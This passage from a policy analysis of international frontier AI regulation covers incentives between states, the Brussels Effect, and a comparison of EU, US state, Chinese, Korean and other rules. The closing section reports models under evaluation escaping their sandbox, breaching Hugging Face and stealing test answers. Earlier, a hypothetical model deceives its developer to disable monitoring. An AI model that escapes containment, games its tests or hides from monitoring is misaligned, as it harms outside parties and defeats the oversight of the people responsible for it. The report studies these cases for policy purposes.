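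Rivalry can remove even this incentive. Suppose the exporter expects another country to release an equally dangerous model anyway. It will then suffer the harm of 9 whatever it does, so holding back would only give up the benefit of 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a general version of this result. In its model, the catastrophe would harm every player alike, so it cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy, and a larger catastrophe does not slow the race.

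In the numerical example, the harm cancels out completely only if a second dangerous model adds no risk to the first. If the second model doubled the exporter's expected harm from 9 to 18, the exporter would lose 9 to gain 8 and would hold back. The added risk is probably somewhere between these two cases. A second model adds little danger if terrorists can already get everything they need from the first, but it could add a lot if each model might escape control independently.

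*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the AI race between companies and between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. That may be too pessimistic, because the rivals face this choice repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that repeatedly choose whether to race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster rises as the leading company gets further ahead of that research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Under some conditions they race forever, but the threat of a future race can also give both a reason to pause now. A government has more to lose from a disaster than a company, since it would also count its citizens' lives, but military competition could push it to race.

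Home governments' actions so far don't fit Guzman's prediction neatly. California is home to most of the leading American developers, so it should be among the most permissive regulators. It passed SB 53 anyway, although a fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. At the federal level, President Trump's order of January 2025 withdrew several of the previous administration's safety measures, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) saw the order as a decisive move towards the industry's interests. Yet in June 2026 the same administration barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Rivalry between countries may explain both federal decisions, because it gives a government reasons to let its companies develop AI quickly while restricting who else gets it.

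### When one market's rules spread

A large importer can sometimes change how companies behave everywhere by regulating only its own market. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) called this the Brussels Effect, because the EU does it most often, and set out five conditions for it.

The market has to be so large that companies won't give it up. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so the EU's rules on recycling old cars barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted. The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff and the power to punish, and it must want stricter rules than other large markets have. Its rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, who don't move abroad to escape a product-safety rule. Banks, however, might move their share trading to escape a tax on it.

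The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that the company can't easily split its product or conduct by market. Sometimes splitting is possible but too expensive, as with Dow Chemical, which announced that everything it made would comply with European chemicals law, wherever it was sold. Sometimes it is technically difficult, as when Google could not easily separate European data from the rest. Film distributors can split their product easily, because they put region codes on DVDs and sell a different version in each part of the world.

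A frontier model that a company runs on its own machines meets most of these conditions at release. Europe has hundreds of millions of fairly rich consumers who won't move abroad to get a better model, and the AI Act is strict. The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain, because the Commission's power to fine these developers is new. But the product is easy to split, since a company can block European users, launch later in Europe, or add filters only for Europeans at a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They contrast this with Apple's decision to put the EU's mandatory USB-C charging port on its products worldwide.

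Training is much harder to split between markets. Few companies would pay for a second training run just for Europe. If the EU made some safety measure during training a condition of sale, a developer would probably apply it once, and users everywhere would get the resulting model. Moving the computers to another country would not let a company avoid the requirement if it still wanted European customers.

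European officials have limited capacity to regulate training because they need American help to inspect it. They also have little influence over a model that its developer never intends to offer in Europe. The rules most likely to spread beyond Europe are therefore those that change the underlying model in a way officials can check once it is finished. A duty to send documents to Brussels can improve safety outside Europe if writing them makes the company more careful, but the company doesn't have to show the documents to anyone else.

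It is hard to publish a model's weights in some countries but not others, so a developer worried about European law may have to follow it for users everywhere or keep the weights private.

Researchers disagree about how much influence the AI Act will have outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to AI while the EU was still negotiating the act. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written after the EU adopted it, warns that the theory may overestimate the act's global impact, given the AI market and the act's content, and adds that it is too soon for an empirical test. Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels Effect is unlikely in the short to medium term.

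Even if European rules do spread, the world may not be better off. Bradford deliberately leaves open whether strict standards are efficient. In the two-model example, an importer whose rules applied everywhere would prevent the first model, which is harmful on balance, but also the second, which is worth having.

### Too many vetoes

Imagine a river with five castles, each of which charges passing boats a toll of 25 coins. A merchant whose cargo would earn 100 coins stays at home, and the castles collect nothing. If each castle had charged 15, the merchant would have kept 25 coins and every castle would have been paid. Economists and lawyers call this an anticommons, in which a resource is underused because many owners can each block its use. It is the reverse of a shared pasture that is overgrazed because nobody can keep others out.

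International mergers work in this way because every major authority has to agree. In 2001 General Electric wanted to buy Honeywell, another American company, for $42 billion. The US authorities cleared the deal after requiring the companies to sell some businesses, but the European Commission prohibited it. Bradford explains that the European decision ended the deal worldwide because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

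Few governments have a comparable veto over a frontier model. They can only close their own markets to it, except for the home state and perhaps a country that hosts the computers. If the company hosts the model itself, it can still offer it everywhere else, so an anticommons is unlikely. An anticommons is more likely for open-weight models, because a developer that cannot keep copies out of a country may want to be sure of its legal position in all the large markets before publishing the weights.

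Banning a model in one country may also achieve very little. Suppose the second model would cause the importer harm of 9, and 7 of that would come from people misusing it in other countries. A ban at home would avoid harm of 2 and give up a benefit of 3, so the importer will allow the model, even though it would be better off by 6 if nobody had released it. Importers have good reason to be strict about harms that local sales cause, such as bad medical advice. But a ban on local sales protects them much less against a catastrophe that could start anywhere, so Guzman's prediction that importers will regulate too strictly is less convincing for that kind of harm.

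### One state in the lead

When most governments can't or won't act, a single powerful one may enforce the rules for everyone. But even that government does less than would be best for the world. A country that loses $50 to the cybercriminals in Verdier's example won't spend $60 to stop them, although the world would gain $140. If it can also collect $25 in fines from them, it will spend up to $75. Each case makes the next one cheaper, because investigators gain experience and targets learn to settle early. Enforcement therefore tends to concentrate in one or a few countries.

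Of Verdier's examples, bank secrecy is the most relevant to AI, because Switzerland was in much the same position as Guzman's exporter. Swiss banks earned fees from foreigners who hid money from their own tax authorities, and other governments lost the tax revenue. Years of negotiation achieved little. Then the US Justice Department threatened to prosecute UBS, the largest Swiss bank, and UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of 4,450 American customers. Congress then passed a law under which foreign banks would face a large withholding tax if they did not report their American accounts. Switzerland agreed to cooperate in 2013, and within a few years a system for automatically exchanging account information had more than 120 members.

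This worked because international banks can hardly do business without access to dollar payments, which the United States can cut off. In AI, advanced chips and large cloud-computing companies give the American government similar power. It could use that power to demand safety measures from foreign developers, but has so far used it mainly to keep chips away from China.

Verdier calls the drawback the World Police Paradox. A leader can make the world better off, but it does so by acting alone, choosing the cases that matter to it and turning its own preferences into global standards. Its strength can also hinder cooperation, because it needs a treaty less and other governments can rely on its enforcement. Those governments mostly accept the leader acting alone when they oppose the same conduct, such as hacking. The serious disputes arise in fields such as antitrust and economic sanctions,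 where governments disagree about what companies should be allowed to do. Frontier AI probably belongs with these fields, because Washington and Brussels see the value of safety laws so differently.

If the United States led, it would also have to be strict with its most successful companies. It did this in 1977, when it prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials while Germany, France and Britain tolerated or even encouraged the practice. American companies complained that they were losing business, and the Justice Department responded by prosecuting foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Britain and Germany then began to adopt and enforce their own anti-bribery laws.

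### The case for letting rules differ

Guzman's theory doesn't explain why an exporting country would act first against bribes paid abroad. Stephan (2012), in *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law*, suggests that the United States may have had selfish reasons. A company that pays bribes needs secret accounts, which make it easier for its own employees to steal and harder for investors to know what the company is worth. Stephan admits that some of this is speculation. But if he is right, an exporting country may restrain its companies without caring about foreigners, as long as the conduct also does enough damage at home.

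He is also sceptical that governments should always coordinate. When a rule's effects stay within one country, separate laws let governments try different approaches and copy the ones that work. The risk that companies will leave also gives governments a reason to drop rules that do more harm than good. A single international regulator would end these experiments, and an industry seeking favours would need to win over only that regulator. Having several enforcers also makes it harder for a government to protect a favoured company. When Tony Blair's government intervened in a bribery case against the arms manufacturer BAE, American prosecutors took up the case.

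Stephan's optimism is about bribery, where people largely agree on what the offence is, so a government that used bribery law to harass foreign competitors would be fairly easy to catch. He finds the effects of competing antitrust laws ambiguous, partly because experts disagree about the best policy. AI safety is more like antitrust, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough. A government could therefore protect a local developer by declaring a foreign rival's tests inadequate.

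Uncertainty about the right rules is also the best argument for trying several of them, because a mistake in a single worldwide standard could affect every country. But governments learn from trying different rules only if they can see the results. A few years would be enough to compare two deadlines for reporting incidents, but not to find out which testing rule better prevents a disaster that might happen once in fifty years. A failed experiment in one country could also kill people in others.

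Lancieri and colleagues are more worried about companies that can leave. They describe regulation as a game in which a government adopts a rule and a company complies or evades it. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad, and the company may respond by leaving the market. If governments tolerate evasion, companies can exploit differences between countries' rules to avoid the stricter ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator, preventing it from enforcing EU law. If governments instead apply their own rules abroad, companies may have to build separate models for different markets or abandon some of them, and they lose the savings from selling one product worldwide.

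In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments will have to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. Groups of countries with similar interests might agree on common rules, but the high stakes push countries towards isolation. They expect governments to insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as over computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where the economic gains are clear.

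Whether it is good that companies can leave depends largely on who suffers when they move to a country with weaker rules. If that country's own residents suffer, its government learns whether the rules were too weak and has a reason to fix them. If people abroad suffer, the country keeps the jobs and tax revenue and has no reason to change its rules. Stephan's argument is therefore stronger for consumer protection than for catastrophic risk.

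It is also unclear how many companies would move. Lancieri and colleagues offer a stylised model with examples but don't estimate the number. Bradford points out that fewer businesses moved to countries with weak pollution laws than critics of globalisation had feared. But moving a chemical plant is slow and expensive, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power in another country without moving its staff.

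## What current frontier rules require and where they differ

The European Union, California, South Korea and China already have binding rules that apply to frontier models, and New York and Illinois will add theirs on 1 January 2027. The US federal government, Britain and Japan rely mainly on companies' cooperation. Most of the binding rules require a developer to write down how it will handle dangerous models. They differ in which models they cover, what officials can do if the developer's plans are poor, and how large the penalties are for a breach.

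### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and stricter duties then apply. The higher threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of business users.

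Under Article 53, developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These basic duties began on 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

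*Article 55* adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details of these broad duties for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory writes a safety framework that defines how much risk it will accept. It sends the AI Office this framework and, at release, a report on each model. It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

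Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. This requirement was one of the most disputed parts of the code. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

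After a model is released, the code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of the leading Chinese developers signed. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

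The Commission's enforcement powers increase in steps. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also request that a developer reduce a risk the Commission has found, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model from the market (Article 93).

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of 20 July 2026, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the testers did, presumably so that the company can't prepare for the next test. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, but only if the model threatens serious damage and the company appears to have broken the AI Act. It therefore could not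 use this power against a dangerous model from a company that had followed every rule.

The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with revenue below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct, which includes refusing it access to a model. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, so signing the code may reduce a company's fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

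The Commission cannot inspect American data centres, but it can partly make up for this by fining any developer that sells in Europe and refuses to give the Commission's testers remote access.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

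California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then replaced most of its text with *S. 8828*, which closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

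A large developer's main duty before release is to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles dangers from using its models internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical, though New York adds that the description must be "in detail".

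The three states require a company to write a framework and follow it, but none sets its own level of acceptable risk. A company that promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen breaks the law if it releases one, while a company that promises only that senior staff will review such a model complies by holding the review. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI, which judged developers' published frameworks weak to very weak and scored the best at 34%.

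The states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company therefore can't simply write a framework and ignore it.

When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. This information can go in the "system card" that leading developers already publish with each model, so the extra work should be small.

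After release, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. In all three states, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. Counting a dollar as a euro, a company with €20 billion in revenue would have to commit about 200 violations in New York, and be fined the maximum each time, to owe the €600 million that the EU could fine it. All three acts apply these penalties only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents,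 but it doesn't face these penalties if it fails to.

Incident reports filed with the states could deter developers more than the states' own fines, if the reports reach a regulator that can impose larger fines. California and Illinois can share them with their own legislatures, governors and agencies, and with the federal government, but neither state's act mentions foreign regulators. New York's office can send them to "other governmental entities", which might include the European Commission.

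New York departs from the shared template in other ways. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The regulator can also write new rules on reporting and publication, so New York's requirements could diverge from California's without new legislation. The final act lacks the whistleblower protections that California and Illinois give to employees who work on safety.

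Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers, from 1 January 2028, to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see the unredacted documents, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

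The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework, and examines the company's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that had faithfully followed a weak framework.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. The duties are nearly uniform, but each state has its own office, deadlines and forms.

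Illinois limits its disclosure duty to models with some connection to the state, much as New York limits its whole act. The other duties in the Illinois act have no such limit, and neither does California's SB 53. None of the acts exempts foreign companies.

### Voluntary testing by the US federal government

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. According to CSIS, the federal government came close to requiring a review before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and offered it only to a limited set of organisations. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said that the White House was considering an order requiring future models to be "proven safe" before release. The order issued on 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme.

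A company joins the scheme voluntarily, whatever the size of its model. It gives the government access to the model before release so that officials can test what the model can do and whether it threatens national security. Around the same time, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

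The scheme has no fine for refusing to cooperate, and the government has not published any duties that apply after release. Foreign developers can ignore the scheme. Companies still have some reason to cooperate, because the government can use its export-control powers against a model that worries it, but outsiders cannot check what the companies agreed to do.

### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

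China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, however much compute the company used. They exempt research and internal use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. If illegal content appears after release, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, shares enforcement with other ministries.

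China's measures rely largely on penalties in its cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Officials can also suspend a service, and can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures give the government a great deal of control over what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, but much less over a dangerous model that a developer keeps inside the company.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

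The act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with €20 billion in annual revenue earns in about half a minute. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

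Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. Britain has no law specific to frontier models. The Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but developers still give the AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily.

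### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, have the widest geographical reach of these rule sets. Twenty companies have signed, including some from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

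No American state requires developers to make that last promise. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed the provision.

Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, and companies have kept them unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for its compliance and other leading developers a C or worse. CSIS says Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos was consistent with its promise. It adds that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict the model, and that another company might have released it.

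### The rules side by side

| Rule set | What triggers it | By release | After release | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notify the Commission; evaluate and secure the model; reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Anyone who places a model on the EU market |
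| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No territorial clause |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Attorney general; an office of the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
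| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Publish a report and file a disclosure statement; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Same as New York | Attorney general; state emergency agency | Same as New York | Disclosure duty has a similar clause to New York's |
| US federal testing | The company's agreement | Give the government early access | No published duty | None | None | Companies that take part |
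| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public | Security assessment and registration for services that can sway opinion | Stop and report illegal content | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Fines under other laws; suspension | Foreign services offered to the public in mainland China |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks | Monitor and respond to incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Conduct that affects Korean users or the Korean market |
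| Japan's AI Promotion Act | AI business in general | Cooperate with government policy | Cooperate with inquiries | None with power to fine | None | No specific duty for frontier models |
| Britain | The company's agreement | Give the AI Security Institute access | No specific duty | None | None | Companies that take part |
| Seoul commitments | The company's signature | Publish a framework; withhold models with intolerable risks | Keep the framework up to date | None | None | Signatories in several countries |

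### Which models, risks and incidents count

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI. Six are American state laws or bills: SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic published for lawmakers.

All nine call for developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. Nearly all also require developers to protect the model's weights, although Anthropic's proposal does not.

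The frameworks differ much more in which models they cover. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that, among the models it tracked, three had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and about fifteen others had taken between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's strictest duties would by default apply to all of these models if their developers offered them in Europe, but the American laws would apply only to the first three. These are outside estimates, because companies rarely publish the figures.

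The rules also cover different risks. The three American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's code covers similar dangers but adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

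CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. This is right about models and mostly right about harm, but the EU's reporting duties are not more extensive than the states' in every respect.

A company that has signed the EU's code must report the theft of a frontier model's weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. In California, New York and Illinois, such a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe. Without such harm, the company might have nothing to report to any of those states, although the thieves could misuse the model later.

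If a model deceives its developer during ordinary use to disable monitoring, and this reveals a much greater risk of catastrophe, all three states require a report even if no harm has followed. The EU defines a serious incident by harm or a security breach, so the deception alone would probably not qualify. In this case, officials get an earlier warning under the American rules.

Comparing deadlines without checking what counts as an incident can be misleading. Even a company that always met the shortest deadline would need separate tests for the American and European definitions. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline in Illinois, but the enacted law allows only 72 hours.

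### Why the rules resemble one another

CSIS argues that the common core arose because the American and EU rules developed together, not because American states copied the EU. It points out that the first influential document on frontier AI was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. State legislators later adopted that number, and the EU's negotiators used it as a reference point when they chose a threshold ten times lower.

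Many of the same people also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported SB 1047 in California before helping to lead work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired the code's transparency working group and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few developers lobbied all the governments, and many of the same civil society groups took part, sometimes with money from the same donors.

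Within the United States, other states have tended to follow California's SB 53, which is weaker than the bill that preceded it. That earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the companies that supplied the computers. After SB 53 passed without those provisions, New York dropped several of its stricter requirements and moved towards the California text. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", because other legislatures found it easier to adopt a bill that industry had already accepted. Illinois's audits are an exception, because California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it.

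This history makes simple copying from Brussels unlikely, but it doesn't rule out European influence. Advisers who worked on both sets of rules could have carried ideas in either direction, and CSIS doesn't trace individual clauses from one text to another. CSIS also addresses only why legislatures wrote similar laws, not whether companies will voluntarily apply European requirements elsewhere.

Much of what the rules have in common began as company practice. The legislature's findings in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, acknowledge that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law required them. The new duties probably add little cost for a company that was already careful, but they may not make it much safer either. They could change more at a developer that had published little, if it falls within the thresholds.

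The shared origin also weakens Stephan's case for letting governments experiment with different rules. If the same advisers and companies shaped most of the rules, the rules are likely to contain similar mistakes. The three American states could all miss the same theft of a model's weights because they use almost the same definition of an incident.

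## Gaps that leave dangerous conduct under-deterred

A rule gives developers no reason to be careful with models or activities it doesn't cover. The current rules leave out models trained with less computing power than a set threshold, and much of what developers do before release. They are also hard to enforce against developers abroad, and even developers they cover may face only a small risk of being caught breaking the rules.

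### Models below the compute threshold

The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to models that pass 10^26 training operations, so they do not cover models below this threshold during training, internal use or release. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer operations, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the disclosure from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

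Anthropic still has some duties under the state laws. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company of its size a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework. But it must report on releases and incidents only for models above the threshold. If someone used a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to attack a power grid, Anthropic might have no duty under SB 53 to tell California. The public loses little at present because Anthropic publishes system cards even for Haiku, its smallest line of models, though it does so by choice for any model below the threshold.

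The European threshold of 10^25 operations covers that same model, which used five times as many. It may still miss some of the Claude models that used far fewer than 10^26 operations, because any that used fewer than 10^25 fall below the European threshold too. The European Commission would then have to designate each of those models individually.

In the May 2026 count that CSIS cites, the three models trained with more than 10^26 operations were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Lowering the American threshold to the European one of 10^25 would have added about fifteen models, making the total covered about six times as large. That may overstate the difference, because Kaplan reports that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall below even the European threshold if the true figure were half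 that.

CSIS expected both companies to pass the states' revenue test easily, so the test made no difference to those three models. It matters more for newcomers. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model with 10^27 operations and still be exempt from the states' main penalties. If its revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, it would not become a large developer until 2028.

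Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI, when the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They also train models on text that other models wrote, and the rules often don't count the compute used to generate it.

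According to Kaplan's figures, as IT之家 reports them, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, but o3 had benefited from much more reinforcement learning. CSIS's list of models above 10^26 includes GPT-4.5 but not o3. On those estimates, a law with a threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

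A developer can stay below a compute threshold by using a large model to train a smaller one. Suppose it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in the laboratory, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 2 × 10^25. The smaller model may be nearly as capable, but the developer can sell it without the release report that California would require for the larger one. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made this way if the computing cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS suspects they realised that developers would find other ways to make small models powerful.

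When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but the final law omits this requirement.

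The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued in November 2026 that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that argument, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks is right that some companies between 10^25 and 10^26 are small, but a revenue test or lighter duties could protect them.

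Even a lower threshold will not work for long if developers keep getting more from the same computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below the European threshold as well. Kaplan would rather test finished models, including for their ability to evade monitoring. But a government that wants to regulate training in advance would still need something like a compute threshold.

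### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse dangerous requests and turned off the filters it uses for customers.

The test environment gave the models no direct internet access and let them install software only through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's answers from its database. They also got into four accounts on other services.

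The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and consisted of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. Anthropic has disclosed similar breaches. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments and attacking outside platforms.

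The intrusion happened during internal use, after training and outside any release. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California was the obvious government to notify. But state officials said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers some cases of deception without physical harm, but the state evidently didn't think this was one.

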